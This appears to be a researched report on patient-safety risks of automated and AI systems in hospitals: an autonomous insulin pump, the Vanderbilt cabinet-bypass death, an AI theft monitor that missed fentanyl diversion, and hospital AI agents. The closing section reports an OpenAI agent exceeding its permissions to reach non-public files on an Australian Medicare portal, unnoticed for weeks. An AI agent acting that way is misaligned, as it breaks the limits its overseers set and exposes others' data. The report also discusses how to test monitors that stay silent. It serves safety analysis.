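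One hazard is that insulin runs too fast for the patient's blood sugar. This can happen if a syringe is the wrong strength, which this ICU already guards against by buying ready-made insulin. It can also happen if a sensor reads too high, and a maximum rate gives only partial protection against that. On the right of the diagram are a low-sugar alarm, the nurse's hourly check and a glucose infusion, which can prevent seizures or brain injury if they come in time.

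Listing the barriers this way makes shared weaknesses easier to see. A sensor that reads too high sends the same wrong value to the pump and the low-sugar alarm, as the slipped transducer did with blood pressure. The main remaining protection is a nurse who tests a separate blood sample. A hospital that dropped manual tests because the pump seemed to make them unnecessary would remove that protection too.

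The methods cover one another's gaps. A bow-tie diagram shows the hourly check as a single box, while the FRAM model shows that the check competes with breaks, washing the patient and emergencies at other beds. The FRAM study would not have listed the closed clamp. A SHERPA analysis based on the written procedure would probably count starting insulin before the prescription as an error, although this may be right in an emergency.

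### What 26 people expected of the pump

Between May and November 2019, the team interviewed 4 former ICU patients, 13 hospital staff, 5 technology developers and 4 people who worked on regulation or standards. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes. The participants were all from the United Kingdom and were responding to a scenario, so the interviews show which concerns exist but not how common they are.

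Attitudes to the technology were generally positive. One patient attributed this to trust in the NHS, saying that people tend to accept whatever its doctors and nurses endorse. Patients' acceptance of a pump is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. All four patients also valued nurses' company, and Sujan and colleagues warn that a hospital might give nurses work away from the bedside once they had fewer pumps to adjust.

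Developers and regulators mostly considered existing safety practice a good starting point. One participant estimated that about 80% of what manufacturers do for medical devices would also apply to AI, and that the other 20% would need new standards. Staff who work directly with patients were less sure that the pump would save time. An ICU nurse said it would probably free up only seconds, because she adjusted pumps while doing other things for the patient.

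Several participants thought the pump's electronic logs would help investigators after an accident, since people's memories and notes are often incomplete. Others worried about how investigators would use the logs. One developer expected clinicians to be held responsible almost by default unless they could prove otherwise. A nurse imagined facing a coroner after a patient died because a pump had stopped delivering noradrenaline (norepinephrine) without alerting her. "It's my pin number, it's still my patient," she said. A British nurse's PIN is her professional registration number, so her right to practise would be at stake.

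This fear can affect safety as well as fairness. A nurse who expects blame for whatever the pump does has good reason to check it constantly or switch it off, and either would remove much of its benefit. Complete logs could increase the fear, because a log might show that nobody answered an alarm for 12 minutes but not that the nurse was resuscitating the patient in the next bed.

Manufacturers may also have reasons to slow an investigation, such as protecting their reputation or valuable training data. Before buying a pump, a hospital would do well to agree with the manufacturer on what data the manufacturer must hand over and how quickly.

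### When to hand over, and to whom

One member of staff gave an example of why the handover is difficult to time. Suppose the protocol allows up to 4 millilitres (mL) of insulin solution an hour, the pump has reached that rate, and after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25 millimoles per litre (a healthy fasting level is about 5). Should the pump go up to 6, 8 or 12 mL an hour, or call someone?

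When a patient's glucose stays high, whether the pump should raise the insulin rate depends on the cause. If steroids have made the patient resistant to insulin, a higher rate may be right. If the line has come loose, a higher rate does nothing until someone reconnects it, and then the patient gets far too much insulin. A sensible rule would be for the pump to call a nurse when the readings no longer match its predictions, even if the rate is still within its limits.

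For falling blood sugar, designers can work backwards from the dangerous level. If *D* is that level, *r* is the fall per minute, and *T* is the total time that staff need to arrive, assess the patient and make a treatment take effect, the pump should call no later than when blood sugar reaches

*D* + *r* × *T*.

Suppose the dangerous level is 4 and blood sugar is falling by 0.05 a minute. If a nurse may take 12 minutes to arrive and 6 to assess the patient, and glucose takes 10 minutes to work, *T* is 28 minutes and the pump should call the nurse at 5.4. If blood sugar is falling twice as fast, it should call at 6.8. A fixed alarm at 4.5 would leave only 10 minutes in the slower case and 5 in the faster one.

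These numbers are invented, but a hospital can measure its own response times. It should use the slow night-time responses, because they do not show up in an average.

If the pump calls staff earlier, it also makes more unnecessary calls. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one professional in intensive care can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms per shift. Over a 12-hour shift, that is at least one every 43 seconds. A request to take over therefore needs a signal that staff can't mistake for a routine alert.

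The pump also has to call the right person. In the Midlands ICU, each patient generally has one nurse. A floating nurse can cover breaks and a nurse at the next bed can cover short absences, while the doctor may be on another ward. Staff would need to record each change of cover so that the pump calls whoever is responsible. Calling everyone at once is risky because each person may assume that somebody else will go. It is safer to call one named person, then the next if the first doesn't respond within a set time.

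The message should give the reason for the handover, the last reliable glucose reading and whether glucose was rising or falling, the recent insulin doses, and what the pump has just done. It should also list relevant information that the pump lacks, such as whether the patient is being fed. Staff then have to confirm that they are taking over. Silencing the alarm should not count as confirmation, because a nurse may silence it just to hear a colleague.

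If nobody answers, a patient like this one can usually tolerate having the insulin stopped for a while, unlike a vasopressor, because high blood sugar tends to do damage more slowly than very low blood sugar. Many ICU patients are also sedated, so they can't show the confusion that often warns of low blood sugar.

### A night shift

Suppose the autonomous pump is giving insulin to a man like the patient in the project's example. The pump is not connected to the machine that feeds him through a tube.

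| Time | What happens | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | He vomits, and his nurse stops the feed. | 9.5 |
| 02:30 | She goes on her break. The nurse at the next bed takes over his care as well as her own patient's. | 8.5 |
| 02:40 | The line that samples his blood becomes blocked. His blood sugar has been falling by 3 an hour, so the pump stops the insulin and calls the covering nurse. | 8.0 |
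| 02:43 | She is holding her own patient's breathing tube and cannot leave. The pump calls the nurse in charge. | Unknown |
| 02:47 | The nurse in charge arrives, reads the message and confirms that she is taking over. | Unknown |
| 02:52 | She tests blood from a different line. | 7.5 |
| 02:55 | The message says that the pump has no information about feeding, so she checks the chart and finds that the feed is off. She leaves the insulin off too. | |
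| 03:00 | His own nurse returns, and the nurse in charge explains what has happened. | |
| 03:25 | A second test shows that the fall has slowed. The pump stays in manual mode until staff clear the line and decide when to restart the feed. | 7.2 |

If the pump had held its last rate and nobody had come, his blood sugar could have reached 4 at about 04:00. An hourly manual test would probably have detected the fall before then, if the hospital still required one.

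If the nurse in charge had not answered either, the pump could have called the duty doctor and then sounded a general alarm. It had time to go through the list because the insulin was already off. For a vasopressor, a three-minute wait between calls could be too long, and the general alarm should sound much sooner.

Staff need to take as much care when returning control to the pump as when taking it away. If the nurse switched automatic mode back on without checking the feed, the pump would still be missing the same information when it resumed.

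### What staff lose when the pump takes over

A nurse who adjusts insulin by hand has to look at the blood-sugar result, the pump and usually the patient. The ICU nurse who doubted the time saving told the interviewers that she checked pumps as part of assessing her patient. An adjustment might bring her to the bedside just as the patient's breathing changes. These visits help her maintain situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

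If the pump makes the adjustments, she has fewer reasons to visit. At a handover, she then has to work out in a few minutes what she would otherwise have learned over several hours. Sujan and colleagues relate this to *Ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the rare and difficult situations while taking away the practice that prepares them.

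The best available measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers measured how often 19 experienced doctors, working without the AI, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

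In the three months before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

This was not a randomised trial, and the review notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, likewise describes the evidence on long-term effects as scarce.

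AI may affect beginners differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures. Their study looked back at only six doctors, so differences between them could easily have influenced the result.

Finding growths on a screen is a different skill from managing insulin, so it would be wrong to apply the Polish percentages to nurses. The colonoscopy AI also left doctors in control throughout, whereas the pump would take over the whole routine. Nurses might therefore lose more skill than the doctors did, or less if they kept adjusting other drugs by hand. Given this evidence, a manufacturer should not assume that staff will keep their skills, but the evidence is too weak to predict how fast they would lose them.

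One of the SAM project's six recommendations is training that maintains core clinical skills and teaches staff the limitations of AI. Regular manual shifts would be one way to maintain those skills. The ICU that Sujan and colleagues describe has 16 beds and about 100 nurses. With every bed full, one nurse per patient and two shifts a day, a 30-day month has 960 nursing shifts. If each nurse managed insulin by hand once a month, about one shift in ten would be manual. Not every patient needs insulin, so the share would be higher among those who do. The hospital would lose some of the pump's benefit in order to maintain the skills it needs when the pump fails.

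### A safety case for the whole ward

Engineers can test a pump thoroughly without learning whether a nurse will be free to take over from it. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) criticise safety assurance that concentrates on technical measures and neglects the people and organisations around a system. In the night-shift example, the pump would pass a technical test because it detected the lost readings, stopped the insulin and called for help, but the patient's safety also depended on who answered the call.

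Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure that covers both. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other ethical concerns), integrated (connecting social evidence with technical evidence) and grounded (building on established safety engineering). The top layer of the argument covers ethics, the next covers the whole system in its setting, and the lower ones cover AI models. A BIG argument for the pump might contain claims like these.

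| Layer | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | No group bears the pump's risks without sharing its benefits. | Interviews with patients and nurses; the hospital's policy on responsibility for accidents |
| Whole system | Someone who can manage insulin by hand arrives within 12 minutes at any hour. | Unannounced drills, including during breaks and at night; records of manual practice |
| Whole system | Staff can start urgent insulin before a doctor writes the prescription. | The FRAM model of verbal orders; tests of an emergency start |
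| AI model | The model does not request dangerous jumps in the insulin rate. | Tests under AMLAS, the method applied to the AI Clinician |

The safety case addresses the fear of blame in its ethics layer. The first claim fails if a hospital saves money with the pump while its nurses take the blame for accidents. Habli and colleagues also argue that people need real freedom to disagree with an AI system, because otherwise their oversight gives little protection.

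Their examples include the FRAM study of the Midlands ICU, which they use to describe the conditions in which a system will operate, including verbal orders. SHERPA and bow-tie results could support another part of the argument, the claim that the team has identified all the relevant hazards. Under the BIG argument, the developer has to justify its confidence in that claim separately, since nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

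In another example, a hazard shaped how a model was trained. A sudden change in vasopressor dose can cause dangerous blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. In 2,160 test cases, doctors made a large change 3% of the time, while an experimental learned policy recommended one 35% of the time. After the developers added a penalty for large changes and altered the model's inputs, the figure fell to 8%, which was still higher than the doctors' rate. A reviewer can trace the harm to the requirement and then to the test result.

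Claims about staff are much harder to test than claims about the pump's limiter. If a hospital ran 60 unannounced drills and someone arrived within 12 minutes every time, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of responses would be slower. The 3,000 test commands for the limiter supported an upper limit on its failure rate that was 50 times lower. Engineers might run those commands in a day, while 60 drills could take months and would pull nurses away from patients.

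The FRAM model also took clinicians and safety specialists months to build, and another hospital could not simply copy it. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care*, which used FRAM to study insulin safety as patients moved between services, found the method valuable but "lengthy and specific to the context". FRAM models are also hard to check. Furniss and colleagues acknowledge that similar studies can differ because analysts make different choices, so a reviewer who disagrees with a model may not be able to show that it is wrong.

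Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases in general improve safety. Organisations mostly adopt them because the idea seems sensible. A safety case can also turn into paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Covering more topics could make this worse, because it is easier to write about fairness than to test whether nurses can take over from the pump at night.

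The BIG argument has not yet been fully tested on an infusion pump. Each of its published examples illustrates one part of the structure, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies of complete systems. Habli and co-author Sujan also worked on the SAM project, so their use of its FRAM study does not independently support either piece of work.

A hospital could limit the effort by studying the ward in detail only where a claim depends on what staff do. It would not need a FRAM model to show that a limiter blocks excessive rates, but it would need a detailed account of breaks, cover and competing emergencies to show that someone will arrive within 12 minutes. If the hospital later removed its floating nurses from the night shift, it would have to run the drills again, even if the pump and its software had not changed.

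## Medication cabinets, a fatal bypass and an AI monitor that missed thefts

In most American hospitals, nurses collect drugs from automated dispensing cabinets, which are sets of locked drawers that a computer opens. Kelman (2022), in *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*, calls these cabinets nearly ubiquitous. They follow fixed rules and do not need AI. In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville bypassed a cabinet's main check, took out the wrong drug and gave a patient a fatal injection.

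### How a cabinet releases a drug

Normally a doctor enters an order, and a pharmacist checks it for problems such as a wrong dose or an allergy. The drug then appears under the patient's name on the cabinet's screen. The nurse selects it and the drawer opens.

Medication cabinets let nurses take certain drugs before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, because some patients, such as one who has stopped breathing, cannot wait. Hospitals call this safeguard bypass an "override". Each hospital decides which drugs its cabinets will release this way.

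### The death at Vanderbilt

The fullest official account is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which combines federal inspectors' findings with the hospital's reply. The patient, Charlene Murphey, 75, had been admitted with bleeding in the brain but was alert. On 26 December, while waiting for a scan, she asked for something to calm her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order reached the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.

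The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into a cabinet in the neurological ICU. The cabinet searched by generic name, so it did not find Versed. According to court documents described in KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*, she then used the bypass, which gave access to many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and leaves the patient conscious. "I chose the 1st one on the list," she told the inspectors. She removed the vecuronium at 2:59.

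The pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes earlier, so a search for "midazolam" should have found it. Vaught used an emergency function to bypass a problem with the search.

She took the vial to radiology, mixed the powder with saline, injected some of it and left. At 3:29 staff called the emergency team, who restored Murphey's pulse, but Murphey died the next day. Several safeguards could have prevented this.

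| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the error |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist's review | The bypass skipped it. No doctor had ordered vecuronium. |
| On-screen warning that the bypass was for urgent orders | Vaught continued past it. |
| Pop-up message and drawer label for paralysing drugs | Vaught did not act on them. |
| Red vial cap reading "Warning: Paralyzing Agent" | She read the mixing directions on the back and did not recheck the name. |
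| Second nurse's check | The hospital apparently did not require one for a bypass. |
| Barcode scan at the bedside | The hospital had not yet introduced scanning in radiology. |
| Watching the patient after the injection | Vaught left, and the hospital's drug policies did not say how to monitor patients. |

A Vanderbilt pharmacist testified about the pop-up and drawer label, NewsChannel 5 reported. Patient Safety Solutions identified the missing second check.

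Prosecutors counted at least ten warnings and red flags that Vaught missed, according to WVLT's *Prosecutors* (2022). Ten independent checks would almost never all fail together, but these warnings all relied on the same person, who believed she was holding Versed and said she was distracted. This is a common-cause failure, caused by a mistaken belief rather than a faulty file. A barcode scanner would have compared the vial with the order regardless of what the nurse believed.

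### How routine the bypass was

Vaught told the nursing board that Vanderbilt's nurses used the bypass every day, even to get a bag of fluids. She said an upgrade to the electronic record system was causing delays at the cabinets and that the hospital had told nurses to work around them. By her account, reported by Daily Nurse, Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 bypasses in three days.

Vaught had an obvious interest in making the bypass seem normal, but another former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, also testified that cabinets were delayed in late 2017 and that nurses could use the bypass to avoid waiting. The cabinets' logs could show how often nurses used the bypass that month, but Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that the practice was widespread.

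If her figure is right, it helps explain why the on-screen warning had so little effect. Suppose a nurse bypasses the cabinet seven times a shift and works 150 shifts a year, and one bypass in 5,000 releases a dangerously wrong drug. The nurse would get a dangerously wrong drug about once every five years. Every other time, ignoring the warning would get the patient the right drug sooner.

### The conviction and the argument about blame

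In March 2022, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a jury found Vaught guilty of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult but acquitted her of the more serious charge, reckless homicide. Prosecutors had called the bypass central to that charge. In May a judge sentenced her to three years' probation, after which she can have the convictions removed from her record. She also lost her nursing licence.

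Nurses have a basic duty to read the name on a vial before injecting it, and a slow cabinet does not prevent them from doing so. The case for holding her responsible therefore does not depend on the bypass. A former colleague who now plans to defend nurses in similar cases said he too would have fired her, according to HealthDay's *Nurse Convicted In Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into Cautionary Tale* (2026).

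The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American body that studies drug errors, gave more weight to failures in the system. In a response to the verdict, published by ECRI, it objected that typing two letters was enough to bring up a paralysing drug, that nurses could not search by brand and generic name at the same time, and that the hospital had stored the drug unsafely. A state investigator testified that health officials believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state did not discipline the hospital.

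These two views are compatible. Vaught made serious errors, and the hospital's arrangements let those errors kill someone. But punishing her did not change the search function, so another nurse could have made the same mistake.

Punishment may also discourage staff from reporting errors. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2022) responded to the sentence by arguing that medical errors should not be treated as crimes, because hospitals need open communication to understand them. Vaught told the doctors about the mix-up as soon as a colleague identified the vial. Vanderbilt did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it. Federal officials learned of it from an anonymous tip and began their inspection ten months after the death. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law giving health workers immunity for mistakes at work, partly in response to the case. Such laws may not lead to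 more reporting, since hospitals can also conceal errors.

### Slow checks and easy bypasses

A hospital that makes the bypass harder to use will delay some urgent treatment. In *Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets*, a survey at two specialist centres in Qatar, nurses complained in 37 written comments that prescriptions took too long to fill, especially urgent ones. The hospitals' policy was to give urgent drugs within 30 minutes of prescription, which may be soon enough for an infection but is too long for a patient who cannot breathe.

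If the bypass is easy, staff start using it to avoid ordinary delays. The literature review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet for medicines* links frequent non-urgent bypasses to queues at the cabinet, poor training and confusion over what the rules allow. Forbidding the bypass would remove none of these causes.

The best measurements of how often staff dismiss safeguards come from a different system, the alerts doctors see when they order drugs electronically. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which average dismissal rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers in each study also judged whether the dismissals were appropriate.

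| Type of alert | Share dismissed | Share of dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

A high dismissal rate can therefore mean careless staff or useless alerts, and it usually means some of both. In one of the studies of dose alerts, doctors dismissed 93%, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those dismissals appropriate. At those rates, doctors would accept 70 of every 1,000 alerts, correctly dismiss about 826 and wrongly dismiss about 104. They would dismiss more useful alerts than they accepted, even though most of their dismissals were right.

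These percentages do not apply directly to cabinets. A pharmacist still checks the order after a doctor dismisses an alert, but a nurse who bypasses a cabinet skips that check.

### What hospitals and manufacturers changed

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the bypass list in March 2018. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because doctors need such a drug quickly in emergencies and the hospital judged a delay more dangerous than a mix-up. In November 2018, after the federal inspection, it also changed the search so that nurses using the bypass had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to see any of the four paralysing drugs. This safeguard is well designed because it adds only a moment in an emergency and a nurse looking for a sedative has no reason to type those letters, although a British hospital would need a different code because paracetamol starts the same way.

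HealthDay reports that the two largest cabinet manufacturers, Omnicell and BD, have updated their machines in response to ISMP's recommendations, and that users must now type more than two letters of a drug's name. Typing "VER" would have ruled out vecuronium. Many hospitals also now require a barcode check of the patient's wristband wherever patients receive drugs. Another proposal is to have nurses select a clinical reason before a bypass. Managers could also learn from those reasons which delays nurses were avoiding.

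Little direct evidence shows how many injuries these changes prevent. Fatal mix-ups are rare at any single hospital, so comparing deaths before and after a change would take many years. The main argument for "PARA" and longer searches is that they block a known route to the error.

*Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* compared reported errors before and after ICUs with 116 beds installed the cabinets. Dispensing errors fell from eight to none. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, though staff may also have become less willing to report errors. Errors in giving drugs to patients rose from 17 to 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that cabinets can control which drugs are taken out, but that preventing errors at the bedside requires another check there.

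Staff can skip that check too. In *Nurses' perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, 48% of operating-room nurses said they used the barcode at most two of every ten times they took a drug from the cabinet, compared with 10% of ICU nurses. Of the operating-room nurses surveyed, 94% agreed that colleagues took drugs every day while someone else was logged in. This habit weakens the record of who took what, which hospitals use to detect theft.

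### The thefts at Erlanger

Hospital workers sometimes steal opioids for their own use, a practice known as drug diversion. Patients may then go without pain relief or catch infections from contaminated drugs. To detect diversion, hospitals compare what staff took from the medication cabinet with what they recorded giving, returning or throwing away. Software now does most of this comparison, and the two leading products both use AI. They flag suspicious patterns for investigators but do not control the cabinet.

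One of these products is Sentri7, from the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer. In June 2026 journalists reported that it had raised no alarm for months while a nurse anaesthetist stole fentanyl at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* relies on a state nursing board order that the nurse signed to settle the case against him.

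According to the order, he admitted that in March 2025 he began taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Around 30 June, colleagues noticed him slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test and the hospital fired him. Its audit then found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, along with other mismatches that "should have been flagged", according to the order.

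The order is good evidence that the alarms did not come but weak evidence of why, because the board licenses nurses and does not examine software. The board wrote that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, denied that the product has such a phase and said the company trains it on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data. The company declined to discuss Erlanger but said it remained "confident in our software". Erlanger declined to comment.

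Terri Vidals, a consultant on drug diversion, suspected user error, because catching this kind of theft is among the software's most basic tasks. Jacob Smith, who oversees drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, suggested that such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. Wolters Kluwer advertises in *Simplify drug diversion monitoring and compliance* that its software detects anomalies in how staff discard drugs, so the company claims to cover leftovers.

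Some of the thefts may have been undetectable by any software of this kind. Suppose a nurse takes out 250 micrograms of fentanyl, gives the patient 150 and keeps the other 100 but records it as discarded. The records balance, whereas they would show a gap if he recorded only 50 as discarded. This could explain why the audit found only about five cases of missing drugs when the thief had probably stolen dozens of times. The software's failure to flag those five is more serious, because the evidence was in its data.

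### Testing a monitor that stays silent

Nurses know within seconds when a cabinet won't open, but a hospital may not notice that a theft monitor has failed, because it would also see no alerts if nobody were stealing. The failure at Erlanger was discovered only because colleagues noticed that the nurse was unwell, which they could do without the software or its data.

A hospital can check whether a monitor works by testing it on cases where the answer is already known. In a study published in 2022, researchers ran Sentri7, then called Flowlytics, on two years of data from ten hospitals, which included 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs. The software found all 22, from a week to a year and a half earlier than people had.

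The result is encouraging, but with 22 successes in 22 cases, the miss rate could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. The study's main author worked for the company that owned the software at the time. Hospitals had already caught all 22 nurses, so the test could not show how well the software detects thieves who are better at hiding their thefts. A program that flagged every nurse would also have found all 22, so a test needs records from honest staff to measure false accusations.

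Past success at ten other hospitals does not show that the monitor works in a particular operating room today. A hospital could check this by entering invented thefts under a dummy patient through the screens staff use, with the pharmacy's agreement so that the entries do not corrupt its legal drug records. If no alert arrives, the fault could be in the model, a setting or a missing data connection. The test would have been useful at Erlanger whichever explanation is right. Hospitals should repeat it after each update and in each department, since a monitor that works well in the ICU can miss everything in surgery.

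A lack of alerts can also be a warning sign. If the software normally raises two alerts a month in a department, the chance of four months without any is about 1 in 3,000, assuming that alerts arrive independently. A hospital that tracked its alert rate would know to investigate such a gap. A newly installed monitor has no normal rate for comparison, so the hospital should keep auditing by hand until the monitor has passed its tests.

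Routine workarounds make thefts harder for the monitor to detect. Wolters Kluwer (2024) lists frequent cabinet bypasses among the anomalies that can indicate theft, but on a ward where every nurse uses the bypass daily, a thief's bypasses won't stand out. If nurses also take drugs under one another's log-ins, an alert may identify the wrong person.

Three specialists told the journalists that they had never seen a public record of such a failure before. The lack of earlier cases is little evidence that these products rarely fail, because a failed monitor produces no alerts and hospitals do not have to report malfunctions in this software to anyone (see the section on American, British and European requirements).

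## AI agents in hospital systems and how they are switched off

The theft monitor at Erlanger could only raise alerts, while an AI agent can also edit records, send messages or close requests through the hospital's other programs. In late 2026 hospitals mostly use agents for office work, and there is no good public account of one that orders drugs, assigns beds or buys supplies by itself. But some agents can already make changes without human approval, so a hospital needs a way to stop one partway through its work.

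### What agents do in hospitals now

In *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, Liu and Liu (2026) judge that real-world use of these agents is still at an early stage and that most agents handle administrative work. Accounts of three American health systems are consistent with this. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) covers agents at UCHealth in Colorado and Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory’s AI chief ready for agents* covers Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

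| Health system | Work given to agents | What they can do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| UCHealth | Documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling | They have no access to ordering, and people sign every order and note. UCHealth lets agents "earn" autonomy in other work. |
| Yale New Haven | Answering, classifying and closing requests to the IT service desk | They can apparently close a request. |
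| Emory | Reminding discharged patients to fill prescriptions; following home blood-pressure readings | They contact patients, and pass worrying readings to a person. |

UCHealth is "mobilizing" its agents, which could mean some are still in preparation. They start in a "shadow-like mode" and gain autonomy only after proving accurate. Yale New Haven's service-desk agent is in use, but the health system is only exploring agents for its call centre. Even closing an IT request can affect patients. If a ward reports that its monitors keep losing their network connection and the agent closes the request too early, the fault may not get fixed.

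Some hospital AI systems resemble agents but take no actions. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026) reports that Children's Mercy in Kansas City uses a model to predict patient numbers over two weeks, with up to 98% accuracy according to the hospital. TechTarget's *3 considerations for health systems adopting AI chatbots* reports that health systems have also connected patient chatbots to their scheduling tools, but this does not show that a chatbot can change an appointment by itself. Scientific American's examples of agents that adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency department's queue describe what the technology promises.

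### How an agent differs from a fixed controller

A ventilator's controller reads a few measurements and adjusts a few settings, so engineers can list everything it can do. But an agent with access to the hospital's bed-management and messaging systems can combine ordinary actions in sequences that nobody has listed. CISA advises keeping AI in building controls within fixed limits. This works for airflow, but a limit on a single number can't ensure that a sequence of bed moves is good.

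*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on testing agents and related systems. It explains that the usual software tests cover only part of the problem because an agent can act differently on two occasions that start the same way. Failures also often arise between parts that each work properly, such as the agent's memory and a program it uses, and an instruction such as "escalate appropriately" cannot be turned into an exact requirement. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time, compared with 105 on how agents behave in evaluations.

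Hospital staff are used to IT systems that are more predictable than AI. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush in Chicago, said that AI does not work the way clinicians expect IT to work: "Every time I put in A, I will always get B."

Agents also work over many steps, so small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 96% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 44% of the time. Liu and Liu cite PhysicianBench, a test of 100 long tasks in electronic health records, in which the best system succeeded at 46%. Newer models may do better. Agents can also finish tasks but do them poorly. In another test Liu and Liu cite, agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored only 32% to 88% on the quality of their triage (judging how urgently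 patients need care).

### A wrong bed status and a late transfer

In this hypothetical case, an AI agent manages a hospital's beds. A woman with septic shock has recovered enough to move from intensive care to bed 12 on an ordinary ward at 14:00. A man with severe pneumonia is waiting in the emergency department for her intensive care bed, which should be clean by 15:00.

| Time | What the agent does | Why the step looks reasonable |
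|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | A nurse reports a broken oxygen outlet at bed 21. The agent closes bed 12 by mistake. | A bed without oxygen should be closed. |
| 13:02 | It postpones the woman's transfer until the next morning. | The ward has no other free bed, and she is safe where she is. |
| 13:03 | It cancels her porter and asks the staffing office to send the ward's spare nurse elsewhere. | No new patient is coming. |
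| 13:05 | It changes the man's request for an ICU bed from "today" to "tomorrow". | The ICU is full until the morning. |

At 15:30 a nurse notices that bed 12 is empty and working, and corrects its status, but nothing else changes. The porter's booking is gone, the spare nurse is on another ward, and the man is no longer on the list of today's urgent requests. A doctor in the emergency department eventually phones the ICU about him. The woman moves at 18:30 and the man gets the bed at 19:30, four and a half hours late.

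A clerk could confuse 12 with 21 just as easily, but would probably speak to the ward when rearranging a transfer, a porter and a nurse, and someone there might point out that bed 12 was fine. The agent made all its changes in five minutes without speaking to anyone.

A closed-loop pump starts to correct its dose once staff fix a slipped transducer, but the bed agent's later changes stay in place unless something makes it reconsider them. A designer could have the agent record which entries each decision depended on, so that correcting the entry for bed 12 prompts a review of every decision that relied on the old one.

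The hospital could also ask a person to confirm the few actions that many others depend on. A hospital with 500 beds might close five beds a day for repairs and arrange several hundred patient moves. A staff member could confirm the five closures quickly and ring the ward if needed. Asking staff to confirm every move would encourage automation bias.

### The Medicare portal incident

In the bed example, the agent stays within its permissions. In a real case in June 2026, an OpenAI agent exceeded its permissions by gaining unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medical care. The portal was administrative and did not control treatment. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence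 that patient records were accessed, and that its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

The Medicare incident is good evidence that an agent with an ordinary task can exceed its authority in a real health system, since both OpenAI and the Australian government accept that it happened. It is much weaker evidence of how a hospital's own agents would behave. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was an internal OpenAI one without the safeguards typical of public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

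An off switch would not have helped, because nobody knew about the incident while it was happening. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its agents' activity, and emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the incident. The agency's security staff first saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government's systems had not detected the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why.

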